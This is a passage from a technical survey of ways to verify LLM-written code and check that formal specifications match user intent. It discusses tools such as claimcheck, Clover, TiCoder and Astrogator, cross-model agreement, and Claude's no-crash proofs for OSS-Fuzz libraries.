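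We don't know how many of the 52 misses came from weak theorems. The author hadn't examined them individually and thought some might be due to `plausible` or errors in the script. Not every detection depended on a theorem. In one case, DeepSeek v3's program crashed during the test because it read past the end of a list.

### Checking a model's claims about code

Formal tools can also check what a model claims about existing code. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, tested this on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent. Their system works as follows:

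1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads both versions, looks up related code and gives an answer.
2. The model describes each version as a list of logical facts, such as where a variable gets its value and which condition controls a line.
3. Soufflé, a program that draws conclusions from such facts, checks whether the relevant variables end up with equivalent values in both versions.

In one question, the original loop continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`, and the other version swaps the two conditions. The model judged them equivalent, but the original reads `str[i]` before checking that `i` is within the text, so it can read memory past the end. The facts included the different order, and the verifier rejected the model's claim.

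| Outcome | Questions | Were the programs equivalent? | Model's answer | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer validated | 9 | Yes in 3, no in 6 | Right | Right |
| Error caught | 6 | No | Equivalent | Not equivalent |
| Error missed | 2 | Yes | Not equivalent | Not equivalent |
| Right answer rejected | 3 | Yes | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

In the two missed cases, the model hadn't retrieved all the code it needed, such as the body of a function that only one version called. The verifier gave three wrong outputs because the vocabulary of facts was too coarse to show, for example, that a `switch` statement was equivalent to a chain of `if` statements.

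The verifier never wrongly confirmed that two programs were equivalent. For someone about to replace one program with the other, that mistake is more dangerous than failing to confirm an equivalent pair. But the verifier confirmed only 3 of the 8 equivalent pairs, and it returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 questions. A checker that always returned "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors, so the three confirmed pairs are better evidence that the method can tell the programs apart, though three is a very small number.

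The system also doesn't check whether the model's facts about the code are true, so a false fact could lead to a false confirmation. The researchers leave this check to future work and suggest using a conventional program analyser.

In a second experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 100 explanations of 20 real bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. People judged 88 of the explanations valid. The verifier confirmed 18 of these, or 36 when the model had five attempts to write down the facts, and none of the invalid ones. The 36 confirmed explanations covered 13 of the 20 bugs.

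### Astrogator and a query that people can read

Ansible is a language for configuring computers remotely, for example by installing software or copying files. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a verifier for it called Astrogator. Its specifications are close to English, so that a user who can't program can confirm them. The request to copy all .war files from a remote machine to the controller, the computer that runs Ansible, becomes

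```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

A hand-built knowledge base supplies technical details, such as the name of a software package on each operating system. Astrogator then determines how the program would change the machine and compares those changes with the query.

The researchers had six models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks. They ran nearly all the programs on virtual machines to determine which were correct, and judged the solutions to one task by hand.

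| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 334 right programs | 277 (82.9%) | 57 (17.1%) |
| 926 wrong programs | 70 (7.6%) | 856 (92.4%) |

Overly strict specifications caused 39 of the 57 false alarms. In these cases, the knowledge base listed only one right answer where several would work. For example, it required the line `LC_ALL=C` in a settings file and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which has the same effect. The other 18 programs used features that Astrogator didn't support.

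One task accounts for 49 of the 70 misses. The request was to copy /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but the models wrote programs that copied the file from the controller. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if the controller's file had the required contents. The researchers acknowledge that the request could mean either, so whether these programs are wrong depends on what the user wanted. Without this task, Astrogator would have flagged 97.6% of the wrong programs.

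Astrogator reports such assumptions, and in the intended design the user would accept or reject them. The experiment skipped this step and accepted any program that could satisfy the query under some assumption. Seven other misses are harder to excuse. The task was to create a file only if it didn't exist, or to restart the machine only if necessary, but the programs overwrote the file or restarted the machine every time. The query allowed this because it didn't forbid extra actions.

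Of the programs that Astrogator accepted, 79.8% were right, compared with 26.5% of all programs. The overall share is low because five of the six models that wrote the programs were small and the sixth was GPT-4. If half of all programs were wrong and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the accepted programs would be wrong. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.5's specifications of C programs was 13%.

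That comparison favours Astrogator, because the researchers wrote the queries themselves. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model would mistranslate a request, or how often a user would approve a wrong query. It also included many wrong programs that are easy to detect by other means, since 643 of the 926 had syntax errors, failed to run or never finished.

### Disagreement among programs

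One way to detect wrong code without a specification is to have a model solve the same task several times and compare the programs' outputs on the same input. If two programs' outputs differ and only one output can be correct, at least one of the programs is wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let E be the probability that a program sampled from the model gives a wrong output on a random input, and let I be the probability that two such programs give different outputs. Two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong, so

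I ≤ E + E = 2E.

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, for example, the model's error rate on the task is at least 10%.

The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python problems, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks on which a model made errors in the first set and 66% in the second. More programs helped, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on the first set, two programs per task revealed 40% of these tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%.

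The method flags a task when the model's programs for it disagree. If the task allows only one right output for each input, a flag is never a false alarm, because at least one program must be wrong. The disagreement doesn't identify the wrong program, even when the other nine out of ten are right. If the task allows several right outputs, two right programs can disagree, so the method can raise a false alarm.

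Programs that agree may all share the same error. On the first set, the average error rate was 19% when the ten programs agreed, compared with 30% across all tasks. Using different models would help somewhat, but Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models still fail on the same tests far more often than chance would predict.

### Solving a related problem

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid shared errors by making the model solve a different but related problem. In their example, a program must replace each question mark in a text with a letter so that deleting some of the letters leaves a target word, or report that this is impossible. GPT-4o solved the task in 7% of attempts and made the same mistake in 23%, so a vote among its programs would choose one with that mistake.

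A specification written by the same model didn't help. The faulty program sometimes reports that no solution exists when there is one, for example with the text "ab??e" and the target "abcde". The postcondition that GPT-4o wrote most often checks this case incompletely, so it accepts both the faulty program and the correct one.

The researchers' tool instead prompts an LLM for one program that lists every valid answer and another that takes an answer and finds the targets that would produce it. The two programs usually need different algorithms, so the same misunderstanding is less likely to produce matching errors. If they are consistent with each other, the tool uses the list of answers to choose among the original programs.

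In tests with three models, this raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% compared with generated tests, specifications and reworded problems. The researchers also prove that a suitable transformation improves on voting, but the proof assumes that language models make mistakes in a particular way, and it doesn't guarantee that any given program is correct. Systems that ask a model for a verdict in plain language can't guarantee this either. Examples are HoarePrompt and Tambon and Papadakis's system, which judges only inputs and outputs.

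### Signals inside the model

A detector can also check code without running it, by examining a model's internal calculations. As a model processes a program, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared the hidden states for right and wrong solutions to the same tasks and found a pattern that distinguishes them. Ranking programs by this pattern worked better than ranking them by the probability the model assigned to its own text or by the confidence it reported when asked.

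The pattern doesn't transfer reliably from one set of tasks to another. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried many ways of extracting it from four small open-weight models, and none worked best on both benchmarks they used. Each method had to pick the right program from four candidates, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. On BigCodeBench, the best method for the model OpenCoder reached 75% when the researchers extracted the pattern from other tasks in the same benchmark. Accuracy fell to 41% when they extracted it from a different benchmark, and to 28% when they extracted it from tasks written by a language model. Using pairs of programs that differed only in the fault didn't help.

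CodeTD, the detector by Voronkova and colleagues, uses attention maps, which record how strongly each piece of text influences the processing of another. It is based on the idea that a wrong program is often only weakly connected to the request. For models with about 7 billion parameters, a randomly chosen correct program scored better than a randomly chosen wrong one in roughly 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark. On a benchmark the detector hadn't been trained on, the range was 57% to 80%.

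Such detectors need access to the model's internals and a set of programs already labelled right or wrong, but they can score a program when running it would be unsafe or when no tests exist. The score is only an estimate, and CodeTD can't show where the error is. A counterexample from a verifier gives a programmer an input to investigate, even when the specification is wrong.

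## Checking that a specification means what was asked

A verifier can't check a specification against a plain-language requirement, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can settle whether the specification is right. An automatic check therefore has to compare the specification with other evidence, such as an English description of it, another translation of the same request, or the code.

The checks below differ in whether they expose weak, over-strict or misled specifications. For sorting, the weak specification required only that the output be in order, the over-strict one required each item to be larger than the one before, and the misled one required the reverse order.

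### Describing the specification without seeing the request

The simplest check shows a model the request and the specification together and asks whether they match. But a model that has just read "sort the list" may expect the specification to describe sorting, and overlook what is missing. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, present a tool that avoids this by splitting the task between two models:

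1. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the request.
2. Another model, the judge, compares this description with the request, without seeing the specification, and reports any difference in meaning.

In one of their examples, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The contract takes a non-empty array `a` and has this postcondition for the result `c`:

```
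ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The plausible-looking contract is wrong because its slice, `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, leaves out the last element instead of the first. In the description, the slice becomes "all elements except the last one", which the judge identifies as contradicting the request.

To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. In 362 pairs, the formal statement is a Dafny contract for a textbook program. In the rest, it is a competition mathematics problem stated in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, another proof assistant. The bad pairs are deliberately altered versions of good ones, as these variants of a Dafny program show. X and Y are the original values, and x and y are the final ones.

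| What the researchers altered | Requirement | Contract | Fault in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Swap two integers | x = Y and y = X | None |
| The requirement | Assign the second integer to the first | x = Y and y = X | Over-strict, because it also demands a new value for y |
| The contract | Swap two integers | The same, but only for X = 0 | Weak, because it allows anything for other inputs |
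| The contract and the program | Swap two integers | x = X and y = Y | Misled, because it describes a program that changes nothing |

Dafny verified the programs in all 182 bad pairs, so a verifier alone would have caught none of these faults.

In about a third of the pairs, the researchers rewrote a specification without changing its meaning, for example by merging two postconditions into one, so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting signs of editing. They kept a rewritten Dafny contract only if Dafny proved it equivalent to the original.

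The table gives macro recall, which is balanced accuracy in percent, so guessing would score 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. The "hints" are a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches. Claimcheck's judge also receives this list.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Single prompt with hints | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
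| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

The hints account for about half of the improvement over a plain prompt. Most of the remaining gain comes from fewer false alarms, not from catching more bad specifications. The published rates for Dafny and Lean make it possible to work out how often an accepted specification would be wrong if half of all specifications were bad:

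| | Faithful accepted | Bad rejected | Bad share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single prompt with hints | 86% | 92% | 8% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 92% | 95% | 6% |
| Lean, single prompt with hints | 71% | 96% | 5% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 87% | 88% | 12% |

Claimcheck does better in both respects on Dafny. On Lean, it misses almost three times as many bad statements as the single prompt with hints, so the single prompt is the better choice there if the main goal is to keep bad specifications out.

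The claimcheck tool missed about 10 of the 182 bad Dafny pairs, but the paper doesn't break these misses down by fault. The plain single prompt missed a quarter of the pairs with an altered requirement, which include over-strict contracts like the one in the table. Even if all of claimcheck's misses were pairs with an altered requirement, it would have caught more than four-fifths of those pairs.

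### Why the separation helps, and when it doesn't

When the researchers removed the English description and had the judge compare the specification with the request directly, macro recall fell by 2.8 to 6.0 points. It fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points when the model writing the description could see the request. The tool then caught fewer bad specifications but accepted at least as many faithful ones, as one would expect if the descriptions had started to repeat the request. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the hints changed the score by less than a point, so the hints weren't simply giving away the answers.

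The benefit shrinks as the judge gets stronger. The researchers compared other judges using the version in which the judge also sees the specification. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 19 to 25 points over a plain single prompt, but Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 0.6 to 3.9. On every language, Gemini's score was within a point of what it got from a single prompt with hints. With that prompt, it scored between 92 and 96, better than claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all four languages. Choosing a better judge therefore mattered more than splitting the task. The researchers didn't test whether Gemini would benefit from the version that hides the specification.

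It is also unclear how well the results apply to mistakes that models make on their own. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than four-fifths of the bad statements negate the right one, which is easy to notice. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier study, Mathesis, that used Lean statements written by a model and labelled by hand. In that study, translating back into English scored 0.65 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while a direct comparison scored 0.85. The judge was an older model, DeepSeek-V3, but the errors were more realistic.

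The judge's main difficulty with a weak specification is noticing what is missing. For example, "The output is in non-decreasing order" is true of sorting and doesn't conflict with the request, but it omits that the output must contain the same elements as the input. Liu and colleagues address this in Monty, their tool for Java assertions, by comparing the clauses of the request and the description in both directions. A clause of the request that is missing from the description suggests that the specification is weak, and an extra clause in the description suggests that it is over-strict.

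### Translating back again

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a formal comparison instead of a judge's opinion, which is not a proof, to check translations of 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model turns a rule into a logical formula, translates the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. The solver Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

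If the formulas differ, another prompt identifies the step that went wrong, and the model repeats that step. Without these repairs, the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. With up to three repairs, the share rose to between 79% and 86%, and to as much as 95% when Claude Opus 4.6 identified the faulty steps for GPT-5.2.

This tests consistency, and a weak specification can pass it easily. If the first formula for sorting requires only non-decreasing order, an accurate English description will mention only order, and an accurate translation back into a formula will require only order. Z3 will then confirm that the two formulas are equivalent. Over-strict and misled specifications can pass in the same way. The solver compares the first formula with one derived from its own description, whereas claimcheck's judge compares the description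 with the original request.

Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledged this limit and used a separate language classifier to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all their repair methods, the classifier flagged a mismatch for about 16% of the rules whose formulas were equivalent and 29% of the others. Equivalence is therefore some evidence of faithfulness, though the classifier makes mistakes on legal text.

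### Comparing the code, the contract and the description

A request for a program usually involves at least three texts: the user's description, a contract and the code. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks each pair in both directions. Dafny proves that the code meets the contract. For the other five checks, GPT-4 reads one text and writes a new version of the other, which Clover compares with the original. It compares contracts by proof, code by running five tests, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing.

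The researchers tested this on 60 textbook programs and four wrong versions of each. Dafny accepted the code in every wrong version, so only the other checks could detect the error. The table shows the share that each check rejected. A version passed a check if it succeeded in any of ten attempts.

| Check | Description altered | Contract weakened | Contract and description weakened | Contract and code altered |
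|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets contract | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New code from contract | 5% | 27% | 35% | 45% |
| New contract from description | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| New description from contract | 57% | 22% | 7% | 45% |
| New description from code | 90% | 0% | 72% | 67% |
| New code from description | 62% | 7% | 30% | 92% |
| All six together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most effective check was to write a new contract from the description and have Dafny compare it with the original. It rejected every weakened contract and every contract altered to match faulty code (the misled case). But it rejected 7 of the 60 correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 wrote contracts with invalid Dafny syntax, and sometimes because Dafny couldn't prove that two equivalent contracts were equivalent. The whole system accepted 52 of the correct programs, or 45 when it tried each check only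 once.

A check resembling claimcheck, in which a new description is written from the contract, rejected only 22% of the weakened contracts. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 noticed contradictions between the two descriptions but often overlooked missing or added information. Newer judges seem much better at this, based on claimcheck's results on altered versions of the same programs.

Clover also found real errors in an existing set of Dafny programs. It could handle 33 of them and rejected 9, of which 6 turned out to be faulty. One program was supposed to decide whether a list occurs inside another. Its postcondition had this form:

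```
ensures true <== (exists i :: ...)
```

This requires only that `true` hold whenever the list occurs, so it does not constrain the result. Presumably `true` should have been `result`. Dafny verified the program even though its last line sets the result to false, which makes the program return false for every input.

Clover cannot detect an error if the code, the contract and the description all miss the same edge case. Sun and colleagues expect this to be rare and report that they never saw it, but their experiment couldn't have shown it because they left out versions in which all three texts were wrong. Even when they weakened both the contract and the description, the code still did the full task, so the checks could detect a mismatch. If a model writes code from an incomplete description, the code may have the same gap.

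Clover also requires the description to determine exactly one output for each input, so it can't handle a request such as "return any shortest path" unless the request is first made stricter than the user intended.

### When two models formalise the same text

A proof can also compare two independent translations of a request. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested this on 96 descriptions of who may take part in a clinical trial. One model reads the text and writes a Dafny predicate, such as age ≥ 18 and BMI < 30. Another reads the same text and writes a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. The postcondition is

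```
ensures eligible == MatchSpec(age, bmi)
```

where `MatchSpec` is the first model's predicate. The second model sees the predicate's name and variables but not its contents. Because the postcondition uses `==`, the proof succeeds only if both models accept exactly the same patients. If only one of them drops a condition or adds one, the proof fails.

This works only if the two readings are really separate. In an earlier version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and verification succeeded for 50 of 52 documents. With separate readings, agreement was much less common:

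| Model that wrote the predicate | Model that wrote the method | Agreed | One missed a condition | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 23% | 43% |

Some contradictions were small, such as age > 18 versus age ≥ 18. Others reversed the meaning, as when one model required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18.

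The prompts probably caused some of the disagreement. The model that wrote the predicate had to follow the text literally, while the other had to infer what the trial intended. Differences between the rows may therefore reflect how well each model handled its prompt rather than how capable it was. Outcomes for individual documents were also unstable. For GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, only 51% of the documents had the same outcome in all three runs, although the overall agreement rate barely changed.

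Agreement was less common for longer predicates. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, it fell from 79% for predicates with one to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more, though only 13 predicates were that long. A fall is expected, since two models that agree on each condition 90% of the time would agree on all conditions in an eight-condition predicate only 43% of the time. Disagreement over a long specification is therefore weak evidence that a particular version is wrong, though it does show which conditions need attention.

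Two of the apparent agreements were worthless. In one, the method called `MatchSpec` and returned its answer, so the proof compared `MatchSpec` with itself instead of with a second reading. In the other, no patient could satisfy the predicate. Maji found these cases with extra checks, including altering the predicate to see whether verification then failed.

### What agreement shows when models share a misreading

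Maji had no reference answers, so the experiment measures how often models agree, not how often they are right. This matters because different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are both right on 60% of requests, make the same mistake on 10%, and disagree on the rest. Comparing their specifications removes the mistakes that only one of them makes, but one in seven of the specifications they agree on is still wrong.

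Hiding the code from a model, as Wang and colleagues did in the first stage of RULER, doesn't correct a misreading of the request, and neither does hiding the request from the model that describes the specification. If claimcheck's judge takes "remove the duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each item, it will approve a specification that requires this, even though the user may have wanted every copy of a repeated item removed.

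### Showing the user an example

An example can settle which reading the user meant without any formal notation, but somebody has to choose one that exposes the difference.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that chooses such examples automatically. A model writes several candidate programs and tests, and the system runs every test on every program. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

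min(p, f) / max(p, f).

A test scores 1 if five of ten candidate programs pass it, and 0 if all ten pass. The system asks the user whether the highest-scoring test is right, then discards the programs that conflict with the answer. An even split removes half the candidates whatever the answer, so three such questions can reduce eight candidates to one.

The same approach can compare specifications. A tool could distinguish the weak specification of sorting from a faithful one by asking the user whether [1, 1, 1] is an acceptable result for [3, 1, 2]. It could expose the over-strict one by asking whether [1, 2, 2] is acceptable for [2, 1, 2]. Most people could answer both questions immediately.

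However, if all the candidates share a misreading, every test scores 0 and nothing prompts the system to ask the user about it. To avoid this, a tool could alter a correct output, as in tests of a specification's strength, and ask the user about any altered output that the specification accepts. This would expose a weak specification even without a better candidate to compare it with.

### What the questions cost

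In a user study, 15 programmers, more than half from academia, had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. The four wrong suggestions came from GPT-3.5 and the correct one from a benchmark. Each participant did three tasks. In one they had only the suggestions, in another they first judged whether two tests were right or wrong, and in another they first supplied the expected outputs of two tests.

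| | Suggestions alone | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental effort reported (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The questions didn't increase the total time, probably because the participants had fewer programs to examine. The improvement from judging tests was statistically significant, but the one from supplying outputs was not. The sample was small. The researchers had also selected tests that would eliminate at least one wrong program, so the benefit may be smaller in everyday use.

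Users also make mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A wrong answer makes the system discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question. The study doesn't show whether people would have rejected 3 if the system had proposed it.

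The first question may provide most of the benefit. In a simulation where the user always answered correctly, GPT-4's first choice of program was right for 67% of the problems in one benchmark when the system asked no questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. GPT-4 is old, but later questions will probably still help less with newer models, because the system asks the most informative question first.

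A user can also approve a readable version of the whole specification, such as an English summary or an Astrogator query. This can reveal problems that no example covered, including an extra condition that makes the specification too strict. But it takes more concentration than checking examples, and the reader has to notice what is missing. Even expert reviewers have approved weak specifications, so an approved summary shouldn't count as proof that the specification is faithful. Examples complement summaries because they show the consequence of a gap.

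### Asking before writing the specification

A model can also ask the developer questions before it writes a formal specification. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 189 Lean tasks of Verina. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task, asked questions, with a limit of either three or ten, and wrote a clearer description. Another copy of the model played the developer and answered from the reference solution. The table shows how many of the resulting specifications passed all of the benchmark's checks.

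| Model that wrote the specification | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 114 | 109 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 | 112 | 124 | 124 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 113 | 122 | 122 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 120 | 121 | 114 |

None of these changes is large enough to rule out chance, although the gains for GPT-5.6 come close. Raising the limit from three questions to ten increased the average number asked from about 2.6 to 7, but no model solved more tasks, so a real user would have gained nothing from answering the extra questions.

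The longer descriptions seem to have been harder for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate. With up to three questions, the number of specifications that compiled fell from 162 to 147, although a slightly larger share of those were right. Most of the drop was in the postconditions. The specification therefore still has to be checked after the request is clarified. The simulated developer also knew the exact answer, unlike a person with only a vague idea of an edge case.

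### Lahiri's research programme

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri argues that turning what users want into checkable specifications should become a research priority. The proposed research ranges from single tests to specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough to generate the program. In the 3DGen project, for example, language models translated descriptions of 20 network formats into such a language, and a verified compiler turned the results into code for reading those formats. Because the compiler is verified, nobody has to check the generated code against the specification, and the remaining risk is that the specification misrepresents the original description.

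Lahiri lists seven open problems:

- **Realistic software.** Most experiments use small, self-contained functions. It is less clear what a postcondition should say about a program that handles many events at once or changes data elsewhere.
- **Choosing what to ask.** TiCoder needs many candidate programs to find a good question, which becomes expensive for large tasks. A better method would rank questions by how many bugs the answers are likely to prevent.
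- **Measuring specifications without a reference.** Lahiri suggests combining tests, altered outputs, answers from users, and comparisons between code and descriptions, because each can miss errors that another catches.
- **Richer logic.** Claims about all integers and recursive definitions are difficult for models to write and for verifiers to test on examples.
- **Presenting specifications to people.** Possible aids include explanations in plain language, templates, and suggestions that state how confident the system is. Researchers have tested few of these with users.
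- **Fitting into everyday work.** Developers would need to see specifications when they describe a task, review code and run automatic checks, because they may never read the code itself.
- **Changes to existing programs.** Most programming modifies software that already exists, so the current code, tests and specifications are part of what the user wants. Someone who asks for a faster search usually expects the results to stay the same, but may not say so.

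## What an incomplete specification can still establish

A specification can be useful without describing everything a program should do. Even a weak specification rules out some programs, and a proof guarantees that the code isn't one of them. For example, the operator of a web server may want to be sure that no request can crash it. A specification can state exactly that requirement without describing what the server's pages should contain.

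Partial specifications can be combined. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of programs that meet two specifications, a program proved against both belongs to S₁ ∩ S₂, which is never larger than either set. A team can therefore prove one property now and others later, without first specifying the whole program.

### Properties that apply to almost any program

The most widely used partial property is memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only memory that it has reserved and not yet released. The language C doesn't enforce this. Suppose a C program copies a name of n characters into a buffer of 64 bytes and then writes a zero byte to mark the end. Before copying, it checks that n ≤ 64. The name fills positions 0 to n − 1 and the zero byte goes into position n, but the last position in the buffer is 63. A proof of memory safety therefore needs

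n ≤ 64 ⇒ n < 64,

which is false for n = 64. For a name of exactly 64 characters, the program overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. A test exposes the error only if it happens to use a name of that length.

A specification can forbid writes outside a buffer without describing what the data is for. The program contains both the size of the buffer and the position of the write, and the rule is the same for every program, so an expert can express it formally once, check it carefully and reuse it. A model also has little opportunity to misread the user. "Remove the duplicates" has two readings, but a program that writes past the end of a buffer is wrong under both.

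A memory-safety rule is easy to reuse because it doesn't specify the program's task. For the same reason, it can't detect a memory-safe program that does the wrong task, such as one that sorts a list in the wrong order.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied this idea on a large scale in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of which are in Google's fuzz-testing project, OSS-Fuzz. A fuzz test runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. Its entry point is a short program that passes each input to some of the library's functions.

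EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how these tests became statements to prove:

1. The researchers took the entry point and the library as a compiled program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. They expressed the expected outcome of the fuzz test as a property of that program.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof against the property.

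In words, the property is

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A fuzz test checks the same condition, but only for the inputs it generates.

Ruling out failed assertions can make the property much stronger, depending on what the test asserts. For instance, the entry point for a compression library might compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the output equals the original input. A proof that this assertion never fails shows that decompression recovers the input, not just that the code doesn't crash. If the entry point contains no assertions, the proof covers only the generic errors.

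The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point, far too many for anyone to read. But since the kernel checks every step, people need to review only the property and the model of the machine.

### What the proofs found and what they leave out

A proof has to cover every path through the program, including paths that fuzz tests rarely reach. If the property is false on any of them, the proof cannot succeed until someone fixes the code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of previously unnoticed errors, including some logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

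Where Claude changed the code, the proof covers only the corrected version, not the copies people had already installed. The count of 239 entry points doesn't measure how often the method succeeds, because it leaves out some targets for which Claude failed to prove the property. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets too.

Anthropic states that the guarantee is also limited to the functions that the entry points use, in a model with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and simulated Linux behaviour. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover errors caused by several threads running at once, code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

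A compiler error can't invalidate a proof about compiled code. However, most servers use x86 or ARM processors, and compiling the same library for them produces a different program that needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete x86 program. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common.

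Most importantly, the property doesn't require the libraries to give right answers. A library could return the wrong text for every XML file and still pass, as long as it didn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. A proof that those failures never occur will therefore miss most logic bugs too.

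Two smaller parts of the October project checked for more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, RFC 1950. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. That proof doesn't rule out errors in the description itself, so the interpreter was also compared with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two gave the same result in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

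### A compressor that doesn't compress

The most basic requirement for compression software is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Like memory safety, this round-trip property takes one sentence and needs no example from the user. In a simplified Lean form, it is

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = data
```

The property excludes every error that loses or changes data. For example, if a compressor drops the last byte, it produces the same output for two files that differ only in that byte, and no decompressor can recover both.

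But these two programs also satisfy it:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
```

They return every file unchanged, so the proof is trivial, and the "compressed" file is as large as the original.

No program can satisfy a specification that requires lossless compression to make every file smaller. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. For n = 2, the only shorter outputs are 0, 1 and the empty file, so at least two of the files 00, 01, 10 and 11 would get the same output, and decompression could not restore both. A useful compressor makes typical files smaller and some unusual ones slightly larger, but "typical" is hard to define formally.

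The table shows which faults each property rejects. The property in the last column requires that a separate, correct zlib decompressor recover the original file from the output.

| Fault in the compressor | No memory errors | Round trip | Round trip with a standard decompressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes outside its memory but returns the right data | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Drops the last byte | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
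| Returns the file unchanged | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Puts the file into zlib format without shrinking it | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The fault in the last row passes because zlib allows uncompressed blocks, which are useful for data that won't shrink. A program can conform fully to the format without compressing anything, so someone still has to measure output size on real files.

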